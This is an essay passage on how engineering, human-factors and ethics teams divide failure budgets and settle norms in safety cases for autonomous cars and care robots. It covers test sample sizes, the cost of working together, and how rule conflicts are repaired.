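The teams also have to divide the permitted failures among themselves. Suppose the message names the true cause in 99% of demands and starts on time in 99.9%, and drivers understand 95% of messages. If these failures never coincide, they add up to 6.1%, so the car gives a true, timely and understood explanation in only 93.9% of cases. If the regulator expects 95% overall, drivers have to understand at least 96.1% of messages. To show this with 95% confidence, the human-factors team has to test 76 people, all of whom must pass. If the team did not know the engineers' figures and aimed for 95%, it would test only 59.

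Mistakes can also arise between the teams even if each does its work correctly. The experiment might use a laboratory display that responds instantly, while the proof assumes a delay of 0.1 seconds and the finished car takes half a second. Somebody has to check that the message, including its timing, is the same in the experiment, the proof and the car. None of the three disciplines naturally has this job, so the manufacturer should give it to a named person.

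Software can help that person keep track. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that some researchers treat the argument in a safety case as a model that a computer can analyse, while others see it mainly as a way for people to communicate. Both views are useful here. After a software update, a program could list every claim that depends on the changed code, but a person has to judge whether an experiment with 76 people still counts as evidence after a change of wording.

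### Is working together too slow?

A manufacturer could object that all this takes too long and ends in vague compromises. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that non-technical participants often propose requirements that nobody can build, that engineers overlook subtle points, and that a group may never agree on what a value requires. Participants at Dagstuhl complained that standards for autonomous vehicles are poor and that engineers and corporate interests conflict on the committees that write them. The late standards for the EU's AI Act also support the objection.

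Feng and colleagues estimate that the nine sets of rules took about 140 hours to develop, collect and evaluate, or 36 minutes per rule. Participants thought they could have saved at least ten of those hours by using the tool from the start instead of reviewing the rules by hand. But the teams were small groups of researchers who had chosen to work together, and a regulator that had to consult manufacturers, insurers and disability groups would need far longer.

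The complaint about vagueness is easier to answer, because a formal rule must state an event, a response and often a time limit. Participants cannot settle a dispute by agreeing that the robot should act "appropriately", but they can still compromise by adding exceptions. *Normative conflict resolution* describes a care robot that must weigh a person's autonomy against the risk of harm when it brings them medicine. What the robot should do depends on how urgent the medicine is, so the rule can treat critical and non-critical drugs differently.

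Shortening ALMI's ban on calling for help from four minutes to one removed a logical conflict, but it also lets the robot override a conscious person's refusal after a minute. Calinescu and colleagues give no evidence that users would accept this. An exception that lifted the ban only when the smoke alarm sounded would also have passed the model checker, and it would have respected the refusal for longer. Choosing between the two repairs is an ethical decision, and people who have fallen at home should have a say in it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) likewise maintains that the whole system still needs an ethical review, however rigorously engineers implement the rules.

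Sometimes a group will not reach agreement. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling a project as a good outcome if the only alternative is a system that violates people's norms. Cancelling is realistic for a prototype but much harder for a company that has already announced a launch date, which is a reason to involve lawyers and human-factors researchers before the engineers start on the proof.
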